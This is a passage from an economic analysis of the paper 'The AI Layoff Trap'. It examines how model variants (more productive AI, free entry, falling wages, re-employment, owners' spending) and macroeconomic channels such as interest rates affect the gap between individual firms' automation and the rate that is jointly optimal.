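| AI costs 0.20 per task instead of 0.30 | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| AI produces 10% more per task | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| Ten firms instead of seven | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| A wage of 0.8 | 46% | 22% | 24 |
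| Displaced workers recover 65% of their wage | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Displaced workers recover 120% of their wage | 71% | 80% | −9 |
| Owners spend half of their profit in the sector | 61% | 35% | 26 |

### More productive AI

In Proposition 6, an AI system produces φ (phi) units per task, while a person produces one. With φ = 1.1, a firm that automated all 100 tasks would make 110 units. Revenue now depends on each firm's share of the sector's output, so a firm that automates more than its rivals also sells more than they do.

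Suppose all seven firms automate 78% of their tasks and one of them considers another. The AI system would make an extra 0.1 units, which sell for about 0.15 at the market price of 1.54. But buyers spend a fixed sum in this sector, so the extra output only lowers the price, and the seven firms together take in nothing more. The firm bears a seventh of the price fall, about 0.02, and comes out 0.13 ahead. Its six rivals lose the same 0.13. A firm therefore stops automating when

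kα = s − ℓ/N + (φ − 1)p(1 − 1/N)

where p is the price. The last term is the 0.13, and adding it to the old 0.65 gives 0.78.

Each firm hopes to win market share, but all seven expand equally, so each still has a seventh of the sales. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The optimum remains at 35% because a single owner of all seven firms would earn nothing from the extra units.

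The extra automation reduces owners' profit to 89.7 per firm, compared with 94.5 when AI only matches a person's output and 92.9 without any AI. Cheaper AI leaves the gap unchanged and raises profit, which would reach 98.5 per firm if AI cost 0.20 per task. The abstract's claim that "better" AI amplifies the excess applies to AI that produces more per task, not to AI that only costs less.

When φ is above 1, a firm's best automation rate depends slightly on its rivals' rates, because extra units are worth less when every firm makes more of them. If the other six firms stopped at 35%, the seventh would choose 79% instead of 78%. A firm therefore no longer has a strictly dominant rate, as it does in the baseline, but the effect is small with these numbers.

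A more serious problem is that the additional 13 points have little to do with layoffs. If displaced workers recovered all their income, layoffs would not reduce consumer spending, yet firms would still automate 85% of their tasks when the optimum is 70%. This part of the gap exists because a firm's extra output lowers the price its rivals receive, a pecuniary externality like that of the second bakery. A cartel would prefer less output in any competitive market, and economists don't usually consider that a reason to restrict output.

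Falk and Tsoukalas's measure leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, so they don't claim that more productive AI lowers overall welfare. In the example, the seven firms make 755 units instead of 700. Outside buyers get 652 of them, up from 588. The sector's current and former workers get 103, down from 112, because the lower price doesn't make up for the additional layoffs.

The size of the effect also depends on autonomous demand (A), which does not affect the baseline gap. More of this outside spending raises the price and the reward for extra output. If A were at its minimum of 350, firms would automate 71% of their tasks instead of 78%.

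In all these cases the price of AI is taken as given. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study an economy that imports AI at a price that depends on the suppliers' market power. They find that cheap AI can lower displaced workers' real wages, and that a supplier with market power can hurt those workers again by raising the price. If the AI in the running example came from a sole supplier with no costs of its own, that supplier would earn the most by charging 0.475 per task. Firms would then automate 47.5% of their tasks, compared with an optimum of 17.5%, and each firm would earn 3 less than if AI had never arrived. The gap would still be 30 percentage points, but most of the savings from automation would go to the supplier.

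### More rivals

Over-automation lowers profits, and low profits normally drive firms out of an industry. The problem might therefore correct itself, since the gap is smaller in a sector with fewer firms. To examine this, Falk and Tsoukalas add an earlier step in which each firm decides whether to pay a fixed entry cost, κ (kappa). Firms enter until one more could not recover that cost.

Proposition 7 applies when there are no integration costs, so a firm automates everything or nothing. It also assumes that each automated task destroys more demand than it saves in costs. The running example doesn't meet that condition, because its saving is 0.70 and its demand loss is only 0.35. Suppose instead that AI costs 0.80, workers spend their whole income in the sector, and the other values stay the same. The saving is then 0.20, the demand loss is 0.70, and the threshold N* is 3.5. Up to three firms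 therefore automate nothing, while four or more automate everything.

| Firms in the sector | Automation | Profit per firm | Profit if nobody automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | None | 333 | 333 |
| 4 | Full | 200 | 250 |
| 5 | Full | 150 | 200 |
| 6 | Full | 117 | 167 |

The outcome depends on the entry cost:

- If entry costs 200 or less, at least four firms enter and automate all their tasks. At a cost of 100, for example, there are six firms, and each earns 50 less than if none of them had automated.
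- If it costs between 200 and 333, three firms enter and none automates.
- If it costs 333 or more, there are three firms or fewer. Entry is so expensive that the sector never reaches the size at which automation pays.

In the middle range of entry costs, the threat of automation protects existing firms from competition even though no firm uses AI. Suppose entry costs 240. A fourth firm would earn 250 if no firm automated, enough to cover that cost. But with four firms, each would bear a small enough share of the demand loss that all four would automate, and each would earn only 200. The fourth firm therefore stays out, and the existing three keep earning 333 each.

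In this example, this threat keeps a fourth firm out only when entry costs between 200 and 250. Above 250, a fourth firm would lose money even in a sector without automation, so Falk and Tsoukalas go too far in attributing the whole middle range to the threat. The threat also requires AI that is barely cheaper than people.

When Proposition 8 restores integration costs, the automation rate rises gradually with the number of firms, profits no longer drop suddenly at the threshold, and the entry barrier disappears. The proposition still assumes that the demand loss exceeds the saving, so the best automation rate is zero and any automation is too much. Free entry leads to over-automation whenever it brings in more than N* firms. Falk and Tsoukalas tested a grid of parameter values and found that this happened in over 94% of the cases that met the proposition's conditions, but that figure does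 not estimate the share of real industries at risk.

This proposition doesn't cover the running example either, but the number of firms that enter can be calculated from the example's profit equation. With an entry cost of 90, seven firms enter. If the cost fell to 50, ten would enter, and the gap would widen from 30 points to 31.5. Even an unlimited number of firms would widen it only to 35 points, so free entry neither solves the problem in this example nor makes it much worse.

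The model also treats new firms oddly. Each entrant arrives with 100 workers and then replaces most of them, which reduces the sector's spending. A real start-up that relied on AI from its first day would never have hired those workers. It could still take business from firms that employ more staff, but the model leaves this out because every firm keeps its 100 tasks.

### Lower wages

Proposition 9 restores the self-correction that Acemoglu and Restrepo described. The wage falls as the average automation rate rises, and each firm takes the wage as given.

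At a wage of 0.8, the saving per task falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and the demand loss falls from 0.35 to 0.28 because each displaced worker had less to spend. Firms automate 46% of their tasks and the optimum is 22%, so the gap is 24 percentage points instead of 30. Both rates are much lower, but each firm bears only a seventh of the demand loss whatever the wage. The threshold N* rises from 0.5 to 0.56, which makes no difference in a sector of seven firms.

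In an appendix, Falk and Tsoukalas work through a case in which the wage falls by 0.05 for every 10 points of automation. Firms then automate about 44% of their tasks, against an optimum of 26%. This spares many jobs compared with the 65% of the baseline, but the wage drops to 0.78. The combined income of current and former workers ends up at 54% of its starting level, almost exactly where it was with a fixed wage and far more layoffs. (In the model, displaced workers recover 30% of the current wage, not of their old one.)

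The gap could close completely only if the wage fell almost to the cost of AI. With seven firms, automation stops being profitable at a wage of about 0.32. All 700 workers would then keep their jobs but earn a total of 221, compared with the 381.5 they receive when the wage stays at 1 and firms automate 65% of the tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas call this resolution "Pyrrhic". It removes the excess automation by making people nearly as cheap as machines, and anyone who cares about workers' incomes would count the pay cut as a loss. They add that minimum wages and the cost of subsistence would stop wages from falling that far. Moreover, wages in this model fall only because of layoffs, so closing the gap would require a handful of layoffs to cut everyone's pay by two-thirds.

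Proposition 9 shows that firms automate more than the benchmark rate, but it doesn't show that owners lose as a result, which the claim that everyone loses requires. If all seven firms automated less, wages would recover and the firms would have to pay the higher wages. Falk and Tsoukalas leave this effect out when they calculate the optimum, because employers who jointly held down wages would be breaking antitrust law. That is a fair reason to choose a lawful benchmark. But once wages respond, each firm in the appendix example earns about 103.0 at the benchmark automation rate of 26% and 103.3 at the 44% reached in the race, so owners do slightly better in the race. Workers do much worse, as their income falls from 71% of its starting level to 54%. With the wage effect included, the rate that maximises the firms' combined profit is about 36%, which reduces the gap from 18 percentage points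 to 8.

### Better new jobs

Corollary 2 formalizes Boston University's remark that better-paid new jobs would reverse the result. The demand loss per task shrinks as the income replacement rate η rises and reaches zero at η = 1. Above 1 the loss is negative, meaning that layoffs increase spending in the sector because displaced workers earn more than before.

Raising η from 0.30 to 1 increases firms' automation rate only from 65% to 70%, because each firm took account of only a seventh of the loss to begin with. The optimum for the firms together doubles, from 35% to 70%. Better jobs therefore close the gap by making a high automation rate worthwhile.

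At η = 1.2, each automated task adds 0.10 to spending in the sector, and 0.086 of that goes to rivals. Firms now ignore a benefit to rivals instead of a harm, so they automate 71% of their tasks when 80% would be best. The right policy would be a subsidy of 0.086 per task. More competition also widens this gap, because each firm keeps a smaller share of the benefit.

Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that skilled jobs in data centres, energy infrastructure and AI-related services could pay more than the jobs AI replaces. But they consider η below 1 far more likely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting drops in earnings.

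η is an average, so it can hide large differences among displaced workers. If half of them recovered 30% of their old wage and the other half earned 210%, η would be 1.2. Under the corollary, layoffs should then be subsidised, even though half of the people laid off had lost most of their pay. The gap measures only firms' sales, which would have risen.

The income replacement rate also covers only people who lose a job, not those who fail to get one. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can grow, unlike those in the layoff model, and AI workers compete with people for openings. With AI at 70% of the human wage, the firms expand from 250 positions to 312. They dismiss about 22 people in a typical run, and 94% of these find work again at some point, but unemployment still rises by 4.1 percentage points. AI applicants win many of the openings, so human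 employment falls by 5 even when dismissals are prohibitively expensive, compared with 12 when they are cheaper. Tracking only the dismissed workers would therefore miss much of the loss in employment.

### What owners spend

In Proposition 10, owners spend a share η̂ (eta-hat) of their profit on the sector's goods. Without integration costs, an automated task takes ℓ of workers' spending out of the sector, and owners put η̂s back. Total spending holds up if

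η̂ ≥ ℓ/s

In the running example this is 0.35/0.70, so owners would have to spend half their gains in the sector, which happens to be the same share that workers spend. In the ten-firm prisoner's dilemma, where the demand loss was 0.80 and the saving 0.40, owners would have to spend twice what they gained, which is impossible.

Meeting this condition never closes a gap. Without integration costs, a gap exists only when the demand loss is larger than the saving, and then owners cannot spend enough to make up for the loss. When the saving is larger, owners can spend enough, but there is no gap to close because full automation is already the most profitable choice for the firms as a group.

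With integration costs, owners' spending does reduce the gap. Firms behave as if the sector had

N̂ = N(1 − η̂) + η̂

competitors instead of N. Beyond the optimum, each further task lowers the sector's combined profit. When owners spend part of their profit on the sector's goods, that fall reduces sales again, and the firm responsible bears some of the second loss as well. It therefore stops earlier. The optimum itself remains at 35%, because owners' spending multiplies total profit at every automation rate by the same factor.

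If owners spend 20% of their profit in the sector, the gap narrows from 30 points to 29. If they spend half, N̂ is 4 and the gap is 26 points, and if they spend 90%, the gap is 13 points. It approaches zero only as owners approach spending everything they earn in the sector. Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably consider this implausible, since even the workers in the example spend only half of their income there.

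If owners spend half of their profits on the sector's goods (η̂ = 0.5) and there are no integration costs, their spending fully replaces what displaced workers no longer buy. With integration costs, a gap of 26 points remains between the two automation rates. The money that firms pay to connect and check their AI systems reduces profit, and in the model, the people who receive this money don't spend any more in the sector. If the engineers and consultants who do this work also spent half of their fees on the sector's goods, both automation rates would be 70% and the gap would disappear. What happens to money that owners save is a separate question, which depends on investment and interest rates.

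Falk and Tsoukalas relax each assumption separately, and no moderate change comes close to closing the gap alone. Combining the changes narrows it further. With a wage of 0.8, an income replacement rate of 65% and owners who spend 20% of their profit in the sector, the gap is 12 points. The lost profit grows with the square of the gap, so it falls to less than a fifth of its original amount. More productive AI would widen the gap. It is therefore much easier to show that the gap stays above zero than to show that it is large enough to matter.

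### Imperfect competition and complementary tasks

For the last two changes, Falk and Tsoukalas give an informal argument and leave the proofs for later work. Unlike firms in the baseline, real firms compete by choosing prices or quantities, and often sell different products. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this changes how firms divide the available spending, but that a firm still bears only part of any loss it causes unless it has the whole market. A firm with a larger share bears more of the loss from its own layoffs, which restrains it somewhat. In the running example, a firm with half of the sector's sales would stop at 52.5%, while one with 1% would continue to almost 70%. This part of the argument is plausible, but firms with market power also choose how much to produce, and an informal argument can't show how the two decisions interact.

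The argument about tasks is weaker. In the baseline, AI can take over any task without affecting the value of the others. In practice, tasks often depend on one another, and automating more of them adds less and less output if people remain the bottleneck. Falk and Tsoukalas agree that this would slow automation and shrink the gap, but maintain that the demand externality survives as long as displaced workers lose income. However, automating some tasks can also make the remaining ones more valuable. If software that enters invoices lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, her firm may raise her pay or hire more accountants. Demand depends on the total income of all workers, which could rise even if the clerks who used to enter the invoices earn less.

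Tasks can also depend on one another over time, which a single-period model cannot include. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* and build models with many periods. In one of them, a firm's senior staff produce 30 per period with AI and 10 without it, so the firm does not need junior workers immediately. But the seniors have a 7% chance of leaving each period, and only juniors who have learned the work can replace them. Although hiring costs the firm 2, it does best by taking on juniors whenever it has none and letting them work without AI until they are experienced. The figures are illustrative, but a firm in this position has a selfish reason to keep people whom AI could replace today. It would therefore automate less, though it would still ignore the sales that its remaining layoffs take from its rivals.

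## Whether the lost spending comes back through other goods, prices or interest rates

For each task they automate, the seven firms in the running example lose 0.35 in sales. In the baseline model nobody else receives that money, though in a real economy somebody would. When a firm stops paying a wage of 1, its AI supplier gets 0.30 and its owner keeps 0.70, less the cost of integration. If they spend or invest what they receive, other businesses gain roughly what the seven firms lose, and the layoff moves demand without reducing it. This is a serious objection to *The AI Layoff Trap*, because the case for an automation tax depends on the lost sales being waste.

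Suppose a task costs almost nothing to integrate, the AI supplier spends all of its 0.30 on staff, electricity and equipment, and the owner spends 30% of the gain, like the supermarket owner in the earlier example. Together they spend 0.51, and the owner saves the other 0.49. This leaves out the 0.30 that the displaced worker recovers, which adds to total income if she earns it in new work but only moves income around if taxpayers provide it. Total demand holds up if someone else borrows the 0.49 and spends it, and falls if nobody does.

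Economists have argued about this for two centuries. Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, holds that production creates its own demand. Whoever sells a good earns enough to buy another of equal value, so an economy can produce too much of one good but not of everything. David Ricardo agreed, while Thomas Malthus thought a "general glut" was possible. Most economists now are somewhere in between. Sellers don't have to spend their income right away, and if many people prefer to hold money or safe assets at the same time, sales can fall everywhere until prices, wages or interest rates adjust. The dispute over AI is mostly about how well those adjustments would work.

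### The Citrini scenario and its critics

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by James van Geelen of the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, revived the old argument in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, then spend the savings on more computing power, which makes further layoffs possible. Output keeps growing while consumer spending collapses. The essay uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that is recorded in the national accounts but never circulates among households.

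Replies to Citrini came within days. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) reported that Wall Street economists and strategists pointed to productivity booms, which have historically raised growth. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered a rebuttal from the large trading firm, which accused Citrini of ignoring the fundamentals of macroeconomics. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht argued that prices dampen a disturbance instead of amplifying it, because more supply lowers the price and a lower price raises the quantity that people buy. He allowed for exceptions, but his main one is growth that feeds on itself, which is the opposite of Citrini's spiral.

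Ghost GDP is the weakest part of the essay. National accounts record every unit of output as somebody's purchase and somebody's income. If consumption collapses while output grows, investment, exports or government purchases must rise by more than consumption falls. In Citrini's own story, companies are buying enormous amounts of computing power, and that money pays chip makers, builders and electricity companies.

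These critics were answering Citrini, not *The AI Layoff Trap*, whose first version is dated 2 March. Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no spiral, because firms choose once and demand settles at a floor. It also has no ghost GDP, because output stays constant in the baseline. Falk and Tsoukalas cite Citrini's essay as an example of the belief that nothing will stop the process, and ask why firms that can see the danger would not stop it themselves. Showing that Citrini's spiral is implausible therefore doesn't rule out the over-automation gap in their model. But the argument that saved wages turn up as spending elsewhere applies to both works.

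Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, made a related argument about jobs in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. It accused the pessimists of the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The firm argued that there will always be more to do because human wants have no fixed limit. The baseline model does fix the amount of work inside its sector, but it lets displaced workers find jobs outside it, through the income replacement rate. Its result requires only that those jobs pay less than the old ones. Unlimited wants are a good reason to expect that there will be some kind of work, but they are weak evidence of what it will pay.

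They also don't guarantee that people will do the work. Fortune (2026), reporting on the a16z essay, contrasted it with the economist Anton Korinek's view that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". Past machines left people with other tasks that they did better, but a system that could also take on the new tasks would not. The economist Tyler Cowen is closer to a16z on unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), he told a New York conference that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. But he expects the adjustment to be hard on people and institutions, and Falk and Tsoukalas's argument requires only that adjustment be slow.

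Direct responses to *The AI Layoff Trap* have been fewer. Mike (2026) reviewed it in *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, on a blog about AI papers, but warned readers that he is not an expert in game theory or economics. The more substantial responses come from researchers who have built their own models.

### Cheaper goods

Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the loss without counting what customers save when the price falls. Including those savings changes the size of the loss and shows where it comes from.

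When firms automate at the rate they choose instead of the cooperative optimum, owners lose 31.5 and workers lose 147, a total of 178.5. But buyers pay 73.5 less for the same 700 units, so the net loss is 105 if a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

The net loss is also 105 if one ignores money and counts only resources. The extra automation covers 210 tasks, uses 63 in AI and 105 in integration work, and frees 210 people. If each of them finds work worth 0.30, they produce 63 of new output, which is 105 less than the 168 of resources used. If each found work worth their old wage of 1, they would produce 210, a net gain of 42. The extra automation breaks even when each person's new work is worth 0.80.

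So the falling price is a transfer, like the one from the first baker to the street's bread buyers. Any waste comes from people ending up in much less valuable work or in none. That depends largely on whether someone else wants to hire them, which in turn depends on where the saved wages go.

Falling prices can help with this, because they let people with unchanged incomes buy more. But they work less smoothly across a whole economy than in Albrecht's single market. Debts are fixed in money, so when prices and wages fall together, mortgages get harder to repay and borrowers cut their spending further. Firms are also slow to lower prices. A company that sees fewer customers often keeps its price, cuts production and lays off staff, so the lost demand leaves people and machines idle. This cannot happen in the baseline model, because the price adjusts at once.

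### Owners' spending, and firms that can't follow it

In Appendix A of the June revision of *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas list five channels through which the lost spending might return and argue that each is blocked or too weak for the firms most exposed to AI.

Falk and Tsoukalas argue that owners who are already rich have covered their basic needs and have the durable goods they want, so when their profits or share prices rise, they buy luxuries, save, or acquire more assets. They don't buy more of the detergent and cheap clothing that the displaced workers used to buy. In economists' terms, demand for mass-market goods saturates as income rises. Falk and Tsoukalas take this from research on how what people buy changes as they get richer, including a 2002 paper by Kiminori Matsuyama on the rise of mass consumption.

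A mass-market firm could try to move into luxury goods, but its factories, brand, distribution network and trained staff all suit what it makes now. On this point the appendix relies on a study by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro of aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s, whose equipment sold for a fraction of its replacement cost. A firm that paused automation to reposition itself would also lose the cost savings immediately and earn its luxury revenue years later, if at all.

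Both arguments are plausible, but together they show only that mass-market firms would lose sales, not that the economy as a whole would. If the owner of a supermarket chain spends her gains on a yacht, the boatyard and its workers receive the money. Falk and Tsoukalas write in their summary of the appendix that their result requires "that displaced wage income not return in full to the modeled sector". That is enough to create a gap between what the seven firms choose and what would be most profitable for them as a group. But the loss is waste only if the money doesn't return anywhere in the economy. Any change in taste also moves money from one sector to another, and nobody proposes a corrective tax when people switch from cinema tickets to restaurant meals.

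The difficulty of retooling adds a cost. While workers and equipment move from one use to another, some stand idle, and equipment that can't be converted loses most of its value. This cost is temporary for workers who find comparable jobs. It is different from the externality in the model, which would exist even if every firm could retool instantly.

On two more of the five channels, new jobs and lower wages, the appendix largely repeats the paper's results on the income replacement rate and the wage. It adds that even if re-employment eventually catches up, laid-off workers will have had bad years in the meantime, and firms can't easily reverse the investments that replaced them.

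### Saving and the interest rate

The fifth channel is the most important. Owners who save part of their gains buy shares or bonds, or leave the money in a bank that lends it. When more people want to lend, interest rates fall, and more houses, factories and power stations become worth building. If rates fall far enough, this investment replaces the missing consumption. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its policy rate, which is how the same automation causes a boom instead of a slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

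Falk and Tsoukalas accept this argument. In a frictionless economy, they write, the demand loss passes through the interest rate to other buyers and justifies no tax. Their own tax is "warranted precisely under these frictions, not in the frictionless benchmark". These frictions are interest rates close to zero and displaced workers who cannot borrow. The abstract leaves out this large concession. Because the model has no interest rate, none of its ten propositions shows what happens when either condition holds. They are building a general equilibrium model around the near-zero case.

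#### When interest rates are near zero

Because savers can hold cash, which earns no interest, a central bank can't push its rate far below zero. If investment would absorb all the saving only at a rate of −2%, the central bank can't cut that far, and the excess saving reduces output and employment. In a 2016 paper, Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning showed that in these conditions decisions that reduce spending do real harm to others, and that taxes on those decisions can help. The same applies to a country that cannot set its own interest rate, such as a member of the euro area. In 2018, Ricardo Caballero and Farhi described a related trap that arises when savers want more safe assets than the economy can supply.

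Farhi and Werning's result supports the idea that layoffs can destroy demand, but not the formulas, because it depends on prices that adjust slowly, while the price in the baseline model adjusts at once. The number of competitors would also matter much less. A displaced worker in the example spends 0.35 less in the sector and, if she used to spend her whole income, another 0.35 less elsewhere. A monopolist would bear the first loss but not the second, so in a slump it would automate too much as well, whereas in the one-sector model only firms with competitors do. The right tax would no longer be 0.30 per task, because it would have to include losses in other sectors, subtract what owners and AI suppliers spend, and allow for the further layoffs that lower sales cause.

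The United States was not in this condition when Falk and Tsoukalas wrote, but mass layoffs could lead to it. The Federal Reserve began 2026 with a policy rate between 3.5 and 3.75%. That was well above zero, but a severe recession could still bring it down that far. Between September 2007 and December 2008, the Fed cut its rate by about five percentage points and reached its lower limit near zero.

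Investment was also strong. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites official figures showing that business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, and that the personal saving rate fell to 3.6% in March. Falk and Tsoukalas present both as early signs of strain on consumers, but the figures fit the objection at least as well. If extra saving is to replace lost consumption, investment has to take over part of consumption's role, as it does in a data-centre boom. One would also not expect a low household saving rate if saving were building up without being invested, although that rate excludes the profits that companies retain, where much of the gain from automation would first appear.

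Such a boom may not last. If data centres mostly sell services that help firms to serve households, falling household incomes eventually make new data centres less profitable. Lawrence Summers, whom Falk and Tsoukalas cite, has argued since 2013 that rich economies suffer from *secular stagnation*, a chronic excess of saving over investment that keeps the interest rate needed for full employment very low. Automation that permanently shifted income to people who save more would tend to increase that excess once the boom ended, although spending on construction tends to reduce it until then.

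Lower interest rates also make automation cheaper, because AI runs on expensive equipment that its owners pay for with borrowed or invested money. This effect is missing from the appendix. If the cost of AI in the example fell from 0.30 to 0.25, the seven firms would automate 70% of their tasks instead of 65%. The gap would remain at 30 points, but another 35 people would lose their jobs, and the recovery would have to include new jobs for them too.

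Government spending could also restore the lost demand, though the appendix doesn't list it. When interest rates are at zero, a government can borrow the excess saving cheaply and spend it on roads, care for the elderly or anything else that employs people. If it spends enough, demand returns even though the central bank can do no more. A case for the automation tax based on near-zero rates therefore depends on the government also having failed to act, or on action having drawbacks, such as a large public debt.

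#### When displaced workers cannot borrow

The other condition matters less to the argument. Someone who has lost her job but expects a good one in two years would like to borrow so that she can cut her spending less in the meantime, but banks rarely lend on such prospects. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people cannot insure themselves or borrow freely, market outcomes are no longer efficient, and a well-chosen tax can make people better off.

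But limits on borrowing don't make the spending vanish. If displaced workers cut back further because nobody will lend to them, the interest rate has to fall further to get others to spend more, which it can do as long as it is above zero. The harm is that the wrong people cut back. That may justify a tax on automation, as it does in Beraja and Zorzi's model, but it is no reason to set the tax equal to the sales that rivals lose. An argument based on borrowing limits also fits badly with the paper's introduction, where Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish their externality from others partly by claiming that it persists when credit markets are complete.

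In its introduction, "The AI Layoff Trap" describes the condition differently again, as an income loss that is "lasting rather than temporary". A worker whose pay has fallen permanently can be expected to spend less, even if she could borrow. Other people could still spend more when she spends less.

### Models that include the whole economy

Some recent models assume that displaced workers always find other work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a study of public services and budgets, fixes the number of workers, lets them move freely between two sectors, and has the wage adjust until everyone has a job. Displacement in this model means that machines take over tasks while the number of people at work stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable for studying the long run, but the model cannot test whether layoffs leave people out of work, because it rules out unemployment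 from the start.

Among the models that do find harm, the closest in spirit is *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In its model, young people earn wages and save part of them for old age. As software takes over more work, wages fall, so the young save less, the economy builds up less capital, and later generations can end up poorer even though technology has improved. The paper's description of smart machines undermining their own customer base resembles *The AI Layoff Trap*, but the mechanism is nearly the reverse. The economy in *Robots Are Us* suffers because people save too little, whereas lost demand in Falk and Tsoukalas's account comes from owners who save too much. *Robots Are Us* also has no competition in which one firm's automation cuts its rivals' sales.

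In a chapter published in 2019, Korinek and Stiglitz argued that AI can always make everyone better off if markets work perfectly and redistribution costs nothing, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Without compensation, falling wages can leave workers worse off. They treat unemployment as a further possibility when wages don't adjust or people take time to change jobs. In their account, most of the harm comes from who receives the income, and the natural remedy is to redistribute it.

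*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) summarises Caballero's 2026 paper on the AI "bubble" as arguing that AI shifts income towards capital, richer people save a larger share of what they have, and their saving and high asset prices can sustain a large stock of capital. The owners' saving then pays for the boom. Since the boom depends partly on how investors value assets, a loss of confidence could presumably end it, and the economy would only then face the missing demand that Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

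#### Two scenarios with opposite results

The most detailed whole-economy treatment comes from the mathematician Erhan Bayraktar of the University of Michigan. Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, models households that differ in skill and wealth, save for bad times and own the capital that firms use. Wages and returns adjust until all markets clear, so output never goes unsold. He calculates two scenarios and compares each with an economy that has no automation:

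| Change from no automation | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital stock | −20% | +63% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

The scenarios differ only in their assumptions. Full automation raises general productivity by about 20% in the adverse case and by almost 50% in the other. In the adverse case, it also makes existing equipment obsolete much faster, and AI is a poor substitute for the workers it displaces. Halfway up Bayraktar's automation scale, low-skilled people do only 20% of their former work, and AI brings the total to just 29%, replacing about a tenth of the work lost. Under these assumptions, output falls because less work gets done, regardless of who has the money to buy what is produced.

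Bayraktar writes that readers should not attribute the fall to "a standalone aggregate-demand force". The result is also sensitive to one assumption about careers. The adverse scenario assumes that automation makes it harder to move from low-skilled to high-skilled work. If automation made that move easier, consumption would be almost twice as high at the same level of automation. Despite its title, the paper gives little support to the idea that lost spending by itself makes a whole economy poorer. It gives more support to the worry about distribution, because even in the optimistic scenario, consumption by low-skilled people with little wealth falls by about 17%.

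One of Bayraktar's estimates applies directly to the first channel in Appendix A. He combines data on who owns American shares with estimates of how much people spend when their wealth rises, and finds that an extra dollar of AI profits raises consumption by about 1.6 cents once share prices reflect it. This suggests that owners' consumption will replace very little of what displaced workers stop spending. But the figure is for a rise in wealth, and people usually spend more of a dollar of regular income. In his model, what owners don't consume also returns as capital, so the estimate doesn't show whether that saving is wasted.

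He judges from the same figure that automation in the United States is slightly past the point where more of it helps consumers and exposed workers. This conclusion depends on his assumptions that, for every dollar of AI profits, broad labour income rises by half a cent and exposed workers' pay falls by 2.5 cents. If their pay fell by only 2.1 cents, the conclusion would reverse.

#### A local economy with two possible outcomes

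In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model a demand problem that arises even though no income is lost and the wage isn't fixed. Firms in a city or region sell services to one another's workers, while owners and the distant AI supplier spend their extra income elsewhere. Each firm either keeps a full team that uses AI or replaces part of the team. A team costs the same regardless of the number of customers, while the cost of AI depends on how much the firm uses. They also assume that a firm with a full team earns more from each additional customer, because people can customise and check the work.

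An example with invented numbers shows that two outcomes can be stable, one where all firms keep their full teams and one where all firms automate. Suppose a full team costs 1 and automating removes 47% of that payroll. If all firms keep their teams, the market is worth 2 to each firm, including 0.5 from the teams' own wages. A firm with a full team earns 0.25 more per unit of market size than one that automates. If every other firm keeps its team, a full team brings in an extra 0.50 and costs an extra 0.47, so the firm keeps it. If every other firm automates, the market shrinks to about 1.77 and a full team brings in only an extra 0.44, which is less than the extra 0.47 it costs, so the firm automates too.

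An agreement to hold back could work here, unlike in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, because a firm that expects its rivals to keep their teams wants to keep its own. Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as the case in which this feedback is too weak to change a firm's decision. But their own result requires fairly particular conditions. In the example, two outcomes are possible only if automation removes between 44 and 50% of the payroll. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. They calculate that the range narrows further if wages fall as firms automate.

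In "The AI Layoff Trap", keeping full teams is best for the city or region in the model, but the calculation leaves out the places where the owners and the AI supplier spend their money. A town that loses its accounting offices to software can enter a lasting slump while the same income pays for houses and restaurant meals in another town. The central bank can't help the struggling town much, because it sets one interest rate for the whole country.

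## What the data show about displaced workers, jobs, spending and profits

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a way to detect the trap in real data. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so if companies laid off many workers and their profits fell anyway, lost spending would be a likely cause. *The AI Layoff Trap* predicts that profits would fall most in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. It names three places to look: customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once; software services, where the number of employees per unit of output should fall measurably; and the back offices of competing banks, which report extensively to regulators. According to the paper, layoffs have not yet reached the scale or speed at which the pattern would appear.

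"The AI Layoff Trap" says that falling profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without the demand externality it describes. That claim is too strong, because profits and jobs fall together in most recessions. Competition can also take away the gains from a new technology without any loss of consumer spending. For example, once all call centres have the same software, their clients can demand lower prices.

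A more basic problem is that profits can rise while firms automate too much. In the running example, firms do lose profit compared with what they would earn if all seven held back, but nobody can observe that alternative. Whether profits fall below their starting level depends on the price of AI:

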